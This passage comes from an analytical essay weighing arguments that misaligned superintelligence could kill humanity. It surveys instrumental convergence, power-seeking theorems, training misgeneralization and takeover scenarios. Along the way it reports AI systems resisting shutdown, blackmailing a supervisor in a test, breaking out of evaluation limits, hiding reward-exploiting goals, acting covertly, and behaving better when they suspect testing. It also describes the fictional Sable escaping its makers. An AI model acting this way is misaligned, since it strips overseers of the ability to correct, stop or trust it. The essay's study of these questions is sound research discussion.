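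Collier thinks a decade like that would change the outcome, because gradual progress gives people more than one attempt at alignment. Her critic compares superintelligence to an asteroid that we have one chance to deflect, and argues that a weak AI that tries to take over and fails gives nobody experience with one strong enough to succeed. This is true, but most of what developers learned from the last harmless system should still carry over if the first deadly one is only slightly stronger, though much less of it will if a thousandfold improvement separates the two.

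## Would an AI with almost any goal seek power and resources?

Yudkowsky predicts that if AI far surpasses humans, its plans will conflict with human survival almost regardless of its goals. He bases this on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require many of the same means. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both need electricity, computers and time, and neither could achieve its goal if someone switched it off.

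The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the idea in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AIs would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He was answering people who assume that an AI with harmless goals will be harmless.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized this idea. He claimed that a few things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People fill out tax returns, he pointed out, because failing to would cause trouble that gets in the way of most other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it.

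An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it does not value its own existence. It also has a reason to keep its present goals. A paperclip-making AI can foresee that if people retrained it to care about something else, the world would end up with fewer paperclips. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping one's goals is more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself need not care about any particular copy. He allows exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others check that it had, so that they would trust it in a bargain.

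Almost any plan that changes the physical world uses matter and energy, and other agents may interfere with it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In a passage quoted in the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, he wrote that this AI would often have a reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to eliminate potential threats if it could. He added that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

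### Some resources, all resources, no humans

Bostrom's passage on pi moves quickly from the claim that an AI would want resources to the claim that it would want unlimited resources, and then to the claim that it would get rid of people. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

Hardly anyone disputes that most AIs with goals would want some resources, but even this depends on the goal. Gallow describes a superintelligence that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would delay the delivery.

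An AI would want all the resources it could get only if more always helped, at least slightly, and nothing else it cared about outweighed the gain. Some modest-looking goals meet the first condition. An AI that must be as sure as possible of having made a hundred paperclips can always count them again, guard them better, or build another instrument to check the count. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the second condition in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He points out that power can be useful to an agent that does not pursue it, and that an agent can pursue power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

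Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire, which would help him but isn't worth the time it would take or the likelihood of failure. Some people have replied that such projects would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about the AI's desires, which were supposed to be unknown. But whatever an AI wants, greater intelligence should let it finish a given project sooner and fail less often, which would reduce both of the drawbacks Gallow cites. Thorstad's bank robbery example is a better objection, because more intelligence would not remove his reason for not robbing a bank.

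Wanting humans gone is a further step. An AI that wanted every resource on Earth could come into conflict with people without hating them, because they would be using things it wanted and might try to stop it. Whether attacking them would serve its goals depends on its chances of winning and on how much it still needs them, since people currently run the power stations. What it would do with people after winning is a separate question.

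### An off switch and three other outcomes

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and several colleagues studied this question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They considered agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each.

In the simplest case, an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and later settle in any of three other states, A, B or C. We know nothing about what it wants, so we rank the four outcomes at random. Shutdown comes top in 6 of the 24 possible rankings, and A, B or C comes top in the other 18. An agent that always gets its favourite outcome therefore stays on three times in four, even though it has no fear of death or desire for power. If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes instead of three, it would stay on 99 times in 100.

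The theorem does not depend on drawing goals evenly at random. It applies to any starting goal, even one that strongly favours being off. For example, shutdown might be worth 10 points, A 3, B 2 and C 1. Those four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them A, B or C gets the 10, so staying on is best. Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds whenever one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options the other choice leads to. At least as many of the reshuffled goals then favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

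"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the value an agent can expect to achieve from its current state, averaged over a range of possible goals. If each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down gets 1/2 on average. An agent that stays on and can pick the best of three outcomes gets 3/4, so it has more power in this sense.

Turner and colleagues also apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. They keep the rules of the game but drop its scoring system and consider every other way of assigning rewards. For most of these, the best strategy is to avoid being caught by the ghosts immediately, because death leads only to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others.

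The agent prefers staying on three times in four only because it can later choose among A, B and C. If a die made that choice instead, an agent with random desires would prefer staying on only half the time, because it would be comparing one random value with the average of three others. Gallow proves more generally that in a one-off decision, randomly drawn desires are equally likely to favour either of two options.

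Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only agents that act optimally and that even superhuman trained systems rarely do, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture that very far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. They did not prove this, and they write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power in their sense takes power away from others. As Thorstad notes, an AI that wanted only to save the whales would also seek power as they define it. The theorem gives some support to the claim that AIs would avoid shutdown and keep their options open, but not to the claim that they would want everything, let alone that they would want humans gone.

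### Gallow's random desires

Gallow grants Bostrom that a superintelligence has desires and that, without careful design, these are a random draw from all possible desires. He then works out what we could predict about its choices, and finds only three tendencies.

One is a tendency to leave less to chance. The value of an act with a single certain outcome varies widely from one set of desires to another, whereas the values of many possible outcomes partly average out. Acts with predictable results are therefore more often the best choice, and also more often the worst. The effect is not large. In Gallow's example with three acts, the most predictable one is best 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable 29 per cent.

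The agent also tends to keep its desires, as Bostrom thought. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or take on new desires that will make it choose a. The possible outcomes are keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If each is equally likely to be the one it now likes best, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three. The arithmetic is the same as in Turner's example. The agent's third tendency, to favour choices that allow more choices later, also matches that example.

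Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that it does not, because abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent still has. They may be right about what counts as irrational. But Bostrom's claim can still hold as a prediction as long as an AI compares plans by its present goals, because a plan that includes giving up those goals will usually score badly.

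Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival or collecting resources. He gives an example in which the option that leads to more choices is also the more dangerous one. An agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same decision again. Because playing can lead to more choices than the safe option, an agent with random desires will tend to play.

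The example is correct but contrived. In most real situations, a dead agent has no choices and a rich one has more than a poor one. Gallow shows that the link between options and survival depends on the circumstances, but it may still hold in nearly all the circumstances that matter. The random desires are also odd, because they include every possible attitude to the agent's own actions, such as a dislike of interrupting a calculation. An AI with enough attitudes of that sort would be very hard to predict. AI companies, however, train for results in the outside world, and Bostrom's argument works best for goals of that type.

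Gallow's stronger argument is that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. So even if random desires made a superintelligence somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, extermination could still be improbable. Gallow also doubts that his three tendencies point towards extermination. An attack on humanity leaves much to chance, because its outcome depends on how people respond, and a world without other agents might offer fewer choices. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes more mildly that the claim about power contains at least some truth but may have little predictive value.

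### Goals that come from training

Thorstad objects to how the theorem counts outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can move between but never leave, in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. If a Dreamland of ten states replaces shutdown in the earlier example, there are 13 outcomes, and a random ranking puts one of the ten dream states on top 77 per cent of the time. By the theorem's logic, most AIs would then choose to enter Dreamland.

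If that is right, there is an easy way to make AIs safe. If it's wrong, presumably it is because a sensible AI would see that the ten dream states are all much the same as being off. But then we can't predict what an AI will do by counting states until we know which differences between them it cares about. The theorem doesn't specify this, so the objection succeeds against any attempt to derive a probability from the theorem. The objection is weaker against Bostrom's informal argument, because an AI that cares about something outside itself has a reason to stay out of Dreamland, however many dream states there are.

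Thorstad also objects that reshuffling goals tells us little about which goals an AI will have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most ways of reshuffling his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing rather than being picked at random. Turner and colleagues accept part of this, acknowledging that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they suspect that rewards which avoid encouraging harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

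Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried in 2023 to extend the argument to trained agents. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that produces the best behaviour in the situations it met during training. In a new situation, goals that accept shutdown are then no more likely than others, so an agent with many other options will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that modern AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases fairly reliably. Under Krakovna and Kramár's assumption, by contrast, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake.

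He is right that trained goals are not random draws, and this makes the theorem a much weaker basis for predicting what real AIs will do. But training could make power-seeking either more or less common than it would be among random goals. Thorstad expects training to make it less common. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that it understood what people want. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to understand that too, and doubts only that training will make it care about what people want.

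### Stockfish, tenacity and having enough

Yudkowsky's own argument for power-seeking relies on what developers train AI to do and does not require an AI's goals to be random. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he argues against the suggestion that companies could build a superintelligence that never tries very hard.

He starts with Stockfish, an example MIRI also uses, which fights for every pawn without feeling anything. He concedes that one could build a version that gives away a pawn or two when it is sure of winning, but says that version would not be simpler. The tenacity comes from the general search for winning positions, so a programmer would have to add something to remove it. This is a good answer to the view that relentless behaviour requires human passions. However, Stockfish is relentless only on the board. It doesn't try to obtain a faster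 computer or prevent its owner from closing the program, although both would help it win. The example shows that strong search produces tenacity within a task, but not how far beyond the task the search will extend.

Yudkowsky's next example is o1, a model that OpenAI trained to solve difficult problems by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. In the process, o1 learned to notice its errors, back up and try other approaches. During a test before release, evaluators asked an early version to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test had kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network and found that somebody had left open the interface that controlled the test's machinery. It then used a method nobody had taught it, starting a new copy of the broken software through that interface with a command that printed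 the hidden text. Yudkowsky argues that the habits that make a model good at hard problems also make it work around obstacles its designers never considered, and that training on harder problems will strengthen those habits.

This argument withstands the objections of Gallow and Thorstad better than any other in the debate. It does not rely on random goals, and it explains why training itself might produce the behaviour. Even so, o1 took only what it needed to finish a task that people had given it. To conclude that an AI would try to take everything, one must also assume either that it has a goal with no natural stopping point or that nothing else it values holds it back.

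One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that companies won't settle for unambitious AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. Lazy AIs are not the most profitable, and if one company settled for them, a competitor would not. This pressure is real, but it favors AIs that work hard on what customers ask for. Customers also want an AI that stops when they tell it to, and a model that took over other people's computers to finish a spreadsheet would not sell well. Competition therefore gives companies a much weaker reason to build AIs whose goals can never be satisfied than to build AIs that persist at a task.

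He also thinks that training will give an AI a messy collection of perhaps a hundred desires. At least one will probably concern the world at large, and the AI could always satisfy it a little better by using more energy. This makes it plausible that an AI would have some desire that can never be fully satisfied, but its other desires might give it reasons not to act on that one. Thorstad's reasons for not robbing a bank work the same way. The argument therefore depends on whether training also produces a desire strong enough to restrain the unlimited one.

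Yudkowsky's remaining argument concerns an AI that is satisfied with a limited result. Suppose it wants only a 99 per cent chance of making a hundred paperclips. It could run one machine for an hour, but it could also build a second AI that makes as many paperclips as possible, since that would produce the hundred too. Building the second AI might even take the least effort. The limit may therefore not last, because an AI that is satisfied with little has no particular reason to make sure that its successor is too.

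The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that a contented AI could build a successor without limits to saying that it would. Building one is only one of many acceptable plans, and running the machine for an hour is easier. Building a successor is also risky by Yudkowsky's own account, since nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, and an AI that wants to be 99 per cent sure of its paperclips should worry about that as much as people do. The argument still deserves to be taken seriously, because the mistake only has to happen once. If each contented AI had a 1 per cent chance of building a successor without limits, the chance that at least one in a line of a hundred would do so is about 63 per cent. Contentment would be a poor safeguard over many generations unless each AI also wanted its successor to be content.

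### What models do when told to stop

Researchers have begun to test some of this on real systems. In 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study of resistance to shutdown so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models received a message that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

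OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when they told it to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Its rate dropped to 2 per cent only when they wrote that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

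The initial rates may have been high because the models thought they were following instructions. They had been told to finish the problems and, at first, had not been told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by making the request clearer. When they told three leading models that complying meant continuing to use the command, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the developers were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing that.

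These results count strongly against the idea that current models value their own survival. They count less against Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on an AI valuing its survival. A model that gets around a shutdown script because it has problems left to solve is behaving roughly as he predicted, but he did not predict how easily a clear instruction would override this behavior. Thorstad compares such a model to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running, yet prefer to stop once someone asks it to, especially if it takes the request as a sign that something is going wrong. This applies only to an AI that cares about what people want. Current models do to some extent, but Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would.

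A test of Anthropic's Claude 4 produced a more alarming result. The testers gave the model access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, which went well beyond finishing a task. But the testers had put the shutdown plan and the material for blackmail in the same inbox, which made blackmail an easy way to complete the story. The test shows that a model can resort to blackmail in a situation designed to invite it, but provides little evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

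In August 2026, METR concluded that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation was scored. Like o1, they overstepped limits to succeed at a test, which is the tenacity Yudkowsky describes. None of these cases shows an AI accumulating resources without limit or trying to get rid of people.

It may also be possible to train some of the behaviour away. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) put small AI agents in a grid where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. They rewarded the agents for choosing short and long games equally often, and for collecting as many coins as they could in each. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad, who thinks the danger of shutdown resistance is exaggerated, objects that this training makes agents worse at their job. In one layout, an ordinary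 agent learns to press the button and collect both coins, while an agent trained to be neutral often plays the short game and misses one. If the same holds for large systems, AIs trained this way will lose sales to ordinary ones, and Yudkowsky's point about competition will apply.

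## Why does Yudkowsky expect AI goals to come out wrong?

A powerful AI is much less dangerous if it cares about people, so the case for extinction depends heavily on what AIs will value. Yudkowsky expects their goals to be wrong even if developers mean well, because he thinks present methods give developers no reliable way to choose an AI's goals. He also thinks they will discover the error only once a system is strong enough to kill everyone.

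### Intelligence without good intentions

Orthogonality, the claim that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, is a reply to people who expect a mind far wiser than ours to see that killing everyone is wrong. Bostrom defended it in the same 2012 paper as instrumental convergence. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill helps an agent predict the results of its actions, but not decide which results to prefer. A superintelligent paperclip maker could pass any exam in human ethics and use what it knew only to predict what people would do. Orthogonality has exceptions, such as a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal.

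The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and companies will build only a few of those. Collier points out that today's most capable AIs learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. If intelligence and values come from the same source, AIs may usually acquire both together, even though an AI could in principle be intelligent without having human values. Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate argument that training will go wrong.

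One reason Yudkowsky gives is that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. If a model wrongly believes that a bridge design will hold, it fails at its task and training corrects the belief. But training won't correct a wrong goal if the model still behaves well in every training case. He concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will.

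### The red barn

Training scores a model on what it does, and many different motives can lead to the same behaviour. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes a hypothetical example from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which people train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a much more capable AI.

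Developers cannot simply look inside a model to find out which motive it has. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares the problem to predicting a person's behavior from the letters of their DNA, and adds that engineers know even less about how a model's numbers relate to its behavior.

The scores can also be wrong, because people make systematic mistakes when they rate a model's answers. A model that learns exactly what they approve of learns those mistakes too. Harms says that if slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery. He also cites GPT-4o, which became sycophantic after training on human approval. Better ratings would help, but people still couldn't tell from them whether a model cares about the people it serves or only about the ratings.

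### Sugar, contraception and dogs

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more surviving descendants, but it produced people who like sweetness and sex, not people whose main aim is to have as many descendants as possible. For our ancestors, satisfying those desires led to calories and children. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, which let them satisfy the same desires without the calories or children.

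He also argues that human desires still served reproduction effectively after people became generally intelligent, and even after they took up farming, and that this changed only later, with a burst of new technology. An AI's goals might likewise look right for most of its development, then lead to terrible outcomes once it has options that its training didn't include.

Evolution is a single case, and critics doubt how much we can learn about AI from it. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the book barely justifies applying it to AI. MacAskill notes that developers want their AIs to behave well in new situations, whereas evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would keep pursuing offspring in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can test a model in thousands of varied settings, partly inspect its workings, and train it away from wanting power. The AI researcher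 Quintin Pope objects in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that evolution shaped minds only indirectly, through genes that set up a learning process, while developers train the whole system directly.

Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy. He thinks breeders who selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely get both, at least within the present range of human behaviour. He also finds it plausible that, if the wisest of these friendly people kept running the programme carefully, it would break down only once the people it produced were far beyond current human ability.

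*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's numbers, to the breeding of dogs. Over some ten thousand years beside humans, dogs acquired smaller adrenal glands than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Training has advantages over breeding because it adjusts a model directly instead of relying on lucky mutations, and because it can give a model the concept of what people want, which no dog's genome contains. According to the essay, however, a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might still replace us with better owners.

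A MIRI staff member, giving a personal view, answered Christiano with the example of tigers. A tiger looks bright orange to humans, but its prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made the tiger hard for deer to see but did not control how it looked to anyone else. On this view, AI training likewise controls only the traits that developers know to test. Even dog breeders, who started with a familiar animal and a clear target, produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

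Harms concedes that AI training differs from evolution in an important way, because an intelligent designer can check, anticipate and adapt, but he doubts that designers will anticipate enough. He imagines a digital copy of a person that edits its own mind until it wants only to do accounting. Almost nothing in current training bears on how an AI should treat such a being, much as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared us for condoms.

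Christiano's breeding analogy describes training better than Yudkowsky's analogy does, and it makes a complete mismatch between training and goals seem much less likely. However, breeders have never given dogs power over people. Breeding is evidence that selection for good behaviour often works under supervision, but it is little evidence of how an animal would behave once it no longer needed its owner.

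MIRI also has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on evolution. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that training for success tends to produce a mind with many conflicting drives, which happen to balance in a way that succeeds during training. He sees signs of this in current models, along with repairs that suppress symptoms without fixing their causes. For example, he describes researchers working hard to keep a model within bounds that then fail when a user switches to Portuguese. This shows that present repairs can be shallow, but it remains an open question whether much better ones are possible.

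### Does it help to count the possible goals?

MIRI often describes the right goal as a small target in a very large space. If countless sets of goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and only a few of them are safe, training can seem almost certain to produce a dangerous one.

The trouble is that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. Consider a rule that answers yes or no for every setting of ten switches. There are 1,024 settings. If a network trains on 900 of them, 124 remain, and

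2¹²⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁷

different rules fit all the training answers. Only one of these is right about every remaining setting, and the average one is right about half of them. Yet when the true rule is simple, such as "yes if most switches are on", a network usually does far better than half. Training does not pick at random from the rules that fit, because it strongly favours simple ones.

In a 2024 essay, Nora Belrose and Pope used this fact to argue against the claim that AIs will probably scheme because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. Their objection defeats any argument that only counts goals, because we can't work out which goals training favours from the number of possible goals.

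The MIRI employee with the tiger example accepts that training favours simple patterns, but thinks the effect is too weak to rely on. A better answer for Yudkowsky is that the simplest pattern may be the wrong one. If raters make predictable mistakes, "say what the raters will approve of" fits their ratings better than "say what is good for people". A strong preference for simple patterns that fit the data would then lead training towards the wrong goal. But better data could make the intended goal the best fit, so this argument does not show that failure is the default either.

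### The first critical try

Engineers often start with methods that fail and improve them by studying the failures. If the first critical try failed, nobody would be left to study it. Developers cannot train an AI not to exterminate humanity by letting it do so and penalizing it afterward. They have to train and test AIs in conditions where people would survive a failure, then rely on the results in conditions where they wouldn't.

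Bensinger compares the problem to that of a ruler whose general might stage a coup. The ruler hopes to stay safe by giving the general only one new soldier a day, but there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed. Before that day, even a disloyal general has good reason to behave, so his good behavior is little evidence of loyalty. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and train him to stop wondering whether a coup would work yet, that training would still have to hold once a coup would succeed.

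Smooth progress cannot remove that day, but it might make the army's last few additions too small to matter. In a passage that Bensinger quotes, MacAskill proposes that humans first align an AI slightly below human level, then use its help to align the next one, and continue this way so that nobody has to align a superintelligence unaided.

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Boaz Barak (2025), who works on alignment at OpenAI, defends a similar view. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish too sharply between systems that people grow and systems that people design. Nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows, with its tens of millions of lines of code, but its makers can still shape it. He also argues that developers have far more control over a model than parents have over a child they raise for 18 years.

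In the comments, Barak considers an AI that rises from intern to manager to mayor to ruler of a country while perfectly hiding hostile intentions. He finds this highly unlikely, because the AI would have to deceive people flawlessly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects increasingly large failures well before one that kills everyone. He allows that people might explain these failures away, but says they would then have had many chances and missed them all.

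A commenter replying to Barak, apparently Yudkowsky, describes the gap as being between failures you can learn from and "failure kills the observer", and argues that methods must still work across it even if the move from one to the other is continuous. Another commenter argues that the gap could stay wide if AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, but a takeover requires a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only scheming AIs below the first level, but their methods would have to work all the way up to the second. The AIs they caught would also be the clumsy schemers, which may differ from the rest in other ways.

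Barak reasonably expects early warnings, since a tendency to deceive would probably appear before the ability to deceive perfectly. But warnings help only if developers find the cause and stop long enough to fix it, and a rapid intelligence explosion might leave them just weeks to do so.

MIRI's position, according to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, is that studying present AIs is relevant to understanding a superintelligence but insufficient. Collier had taken Yudkowsky and Soares to be saying that it teaches us nothing about one. Responding to Bensinger, MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure that it is insufficient, given that nearly human-level AIs could do some of the work.

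Bensinger expects "basically none" of the necessary progress to come from humans and AIs below the superhuman level. He thinks slightly superhuman AIs would be stumped, wrong without knowing it, visibly useless, or clever enough to see that helping is against their interests. His list leaves out an AI that finds a good idea that people can check. Harms replies that alignment resembles computer security, where checking 90 per cent of a bank's software doesn't make the money 90 per cent safe. This is a fair warning about partial checks, but it doesn't show that full checks are impossible. Nobody can yet demonstrate that a powerful AI would have the intended goals, which is reason enough for serious alarm, but the same ignorance makes it hard to be nearly certain that its goals would be wrong.

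### What experiments have found

Everyday use of chatbots gives some grounds for optimism. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, professed love to a journalist and tried to break up his marriage. Collier observes that by 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility was extremely rare. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he expects training to produce good behaviour in the situations it covers.

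Training can also change much more than its designers intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the model did not mention to the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the trained model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. This effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. The result supports MIRI's warning about traits that nobody is testing. However, the model seems to have learned a general malice, of which the bad code was one sign, and malice is much more recognisable than the alien goal Yudkowsky predicts.

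Unintended motives can also be kind. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes a 2026 report in which Anthropic had models grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 per cent of the time when a negative grade would supposedly get the transcript's author punished, but only 3 per cent of the time when a positive grade would. If the models were trying to spare the author, many people would approve of the motive, but the models put it ahead of the accurate grading a developer would want.

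Researchers have had some success at finding hidden goals. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams who did not know the goal to look for it. The three teams with access to the model's internal numbers and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This shows that inspecting a model's internals and training data can reveal more than its behaviour does, at least when people understand the hidden goal and the model is too weak to defeat the inspectors.

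Training can also reduce deception, up to a point. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AIs for scheming, taught two models to reason about written rules against covert action before they acted. In tests unlike the training cases, the rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also stated more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

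That problem could get worse as models improve, because a more capable AI will be better at telling a test from a real opportunity. Barak complains that no experiment on present systems seems able to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. One commenter replied that their expectations would change substantially, though probably not their overall verdict, if models almost never failed safety tasks within their abilities, which would include not lying in their written reasoning and not deleting codebases. Present systems could in principle meet that standard. OpenAI's 0.4 per cent rate of covert action comes close on one kind of test, but a model that runs a million tasks a day at that rate would still act covertly 4,000 times a day.

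## Could a misaligned AI overpower humanity and kill everyone?

An AI with the wrong goals can kill everyone only if it can defeat the people who would try to stop it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of making humanity lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Yudkowsky is talking about a superintelligence that can do all of this. He thinks it would beat humanity as surely as a chess engine beats a person, and that everyone might die before anyone knew they had an opponent.

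### The world as a chessboard

The best chess programs beat every human player, even when they run on a laptop. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks his audience to picture the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines take in more information and look further ahead than we do. You can know that you will lose to the chess program Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play. MIRI thinks the real world is even worse for the weaker player than chess, because it offers many more possible moves. People could anticipate a hundred ways for a superintelligence to attack and still miss the one it used.

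The chess analogy is a good reply to anyone who concludes that an AI couldn't win because they can't think of a way for it to do so. But in chess both sides start with the same pieces, and a grandmaster who starts with an extra queen can beat the best engine. In a conflict with a new superintelligence, people would start with the power stations, factories and armies, while the AI would start with whatever its makers and users had connected it to. MIRI expects that to be a lot, since companies build AI to change the world and give it the access it needs. Still, the result would depend on the size of the human head start as well as on the gap in intelligence, which is all the chess analogy covers.

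Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity facing an AI to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army, in a passage Kraus quotes. The modern army would win because its factories have already made the weapons. An engineer sent back to 1825 with every modern blueprint but no tools would be much less frightening, at least for the first few years. The comparison therefore assumes that the AI has already had time to build things.

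Even critics of the book often accept that a superintelligence could overpower humanity. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an unfriendly review, calls this the book's strongest argument and agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill us. The harder questions are how soon it could do so and whether it could kill everyone.

### Yudkowsky's lower bound

When people ask Yudkowsky how an AI could kill everyone, he usually talks about nanotechnology, machines built on the scale of molecules. In the scenario he sketches in *AGI Ruin*, people unknowingly help an AI build microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the planet unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well, because a mind far cleverer than his would presumably find something better. He isn't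 predicting that it would use this plan.

This lower bound depends on whether such machines are possible. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that living cells already are such machines. Algae are microscopic, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. They argue that a competent designer could do much better than evolution, which left a lot of bad engineering in place, such as the giraffe nerve that runs from the brain down the whole neck and back up to the throat.

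Yudkowsky and Soares make a convincing case that the machines are possible, but not that anyone could invent them quickly. They admire the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that all the books ever written would fit into a speck of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide. Feynman was right about what physics allows. But after more than sixty years of work by one of the world's largest industries, the storage element of a modern memory card is still bigger than Feynman's speck and holds about a fifty-seventh as much, by Yudkowsky and Soares's own figures. A superintelligence would presumably be faster, but the example doesn't show how much faster.

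The book itself tells a slower story, in which people stay alive for much of the AI's takeover rather than all dropping dead in the same second. The fictional AI, Sable, gets past its makers' safeguards, steals a copy of itself and runs where nobody is watching. It starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories. Eventually it covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space.

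Kraus objects that people could have stopped Sable, the AI in the story, at each obstacle it gets past. If its makers had guarded their files better, it might not have escaped. Cheap AI models could read everything a more powerful one writes and look for signs of malice. Kraus also finds the humans in the story implausibly passive. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies that notice its cyberattacks blame human hackers.

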